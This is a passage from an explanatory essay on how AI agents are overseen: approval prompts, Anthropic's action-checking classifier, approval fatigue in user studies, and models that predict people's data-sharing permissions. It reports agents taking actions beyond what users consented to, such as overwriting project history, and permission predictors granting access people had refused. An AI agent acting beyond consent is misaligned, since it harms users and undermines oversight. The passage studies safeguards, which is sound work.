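Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured, the model would block about 8 of these and 40 harmless ones. If every block went to a person, they would see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. People might take such requests more seriously. But in the group that had a model's help in Yan's study, the model referred ten actions to each participant, including all seven unwanted ones, and participants still approved 46% of the unwanted ones. It may be safer to keep an action blocked until the user clearly asks for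 it, as auto mode usually does, than to ask the user to approve it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the model's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

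*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that better models can't fully solve this, because users' instructions leave out some of what matters. Of the 21 agent products it reviewed as of April 2026, 15 asked people for approval as the agent worked, and none used a model to check each action against what the user wanted. Auto mode has since made such checks common, but the argument still holds for the shop. If nobody has mentioned that the accountants need the invoices, a checking model is no more likely to know it than the agent is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

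### Predicting what the person would say

Software could also learn from a person's past decisions and stop asking when it can predict the answer. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how much it does alone based on a developer's earlier corrections and choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such predictions can be. They asked 205 people whether an assistant should share specific personal data in imagined situations, such as giving their passport details to a travel service. A language model then predicted each person's other decisions from that person's answers and those of similar people.

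The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. But people had agreed to share in 69% of the cases studied, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right that often. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting yes. With a full record, it still granted permission in about 15% of the cases where the person had refused. When it made predictions only if it was highly confident, 94.4% were right, but these covered just 26% of the decisions, so people would have had to make the other 74% themselves.

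The study included only cases where people had said they would always or never share the data, which are probably easier to predict than cases where they were unsure. People also disagreed most about some of the most sensitive data, such as account passwords and passport documents, so the predictions may be least reliable where a mistake would do the most harm.

The problem is larger if the software learns from real approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. A program that perfectly predicted the clicks of Anthropic's testers would approve 86% of the dangerous commands. What people say beforehand is also an imperfect guide. In Yan's third group, participants approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they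 may have approved the actions without much thought.

Yan suggests using predictions to propose rules rather than to make decisions. If a person keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that colleague and still requires approval for anyone new. The rule would take effect only if the person agreed, so the agent would act on the person's permission rather than on a guess about what they would say.
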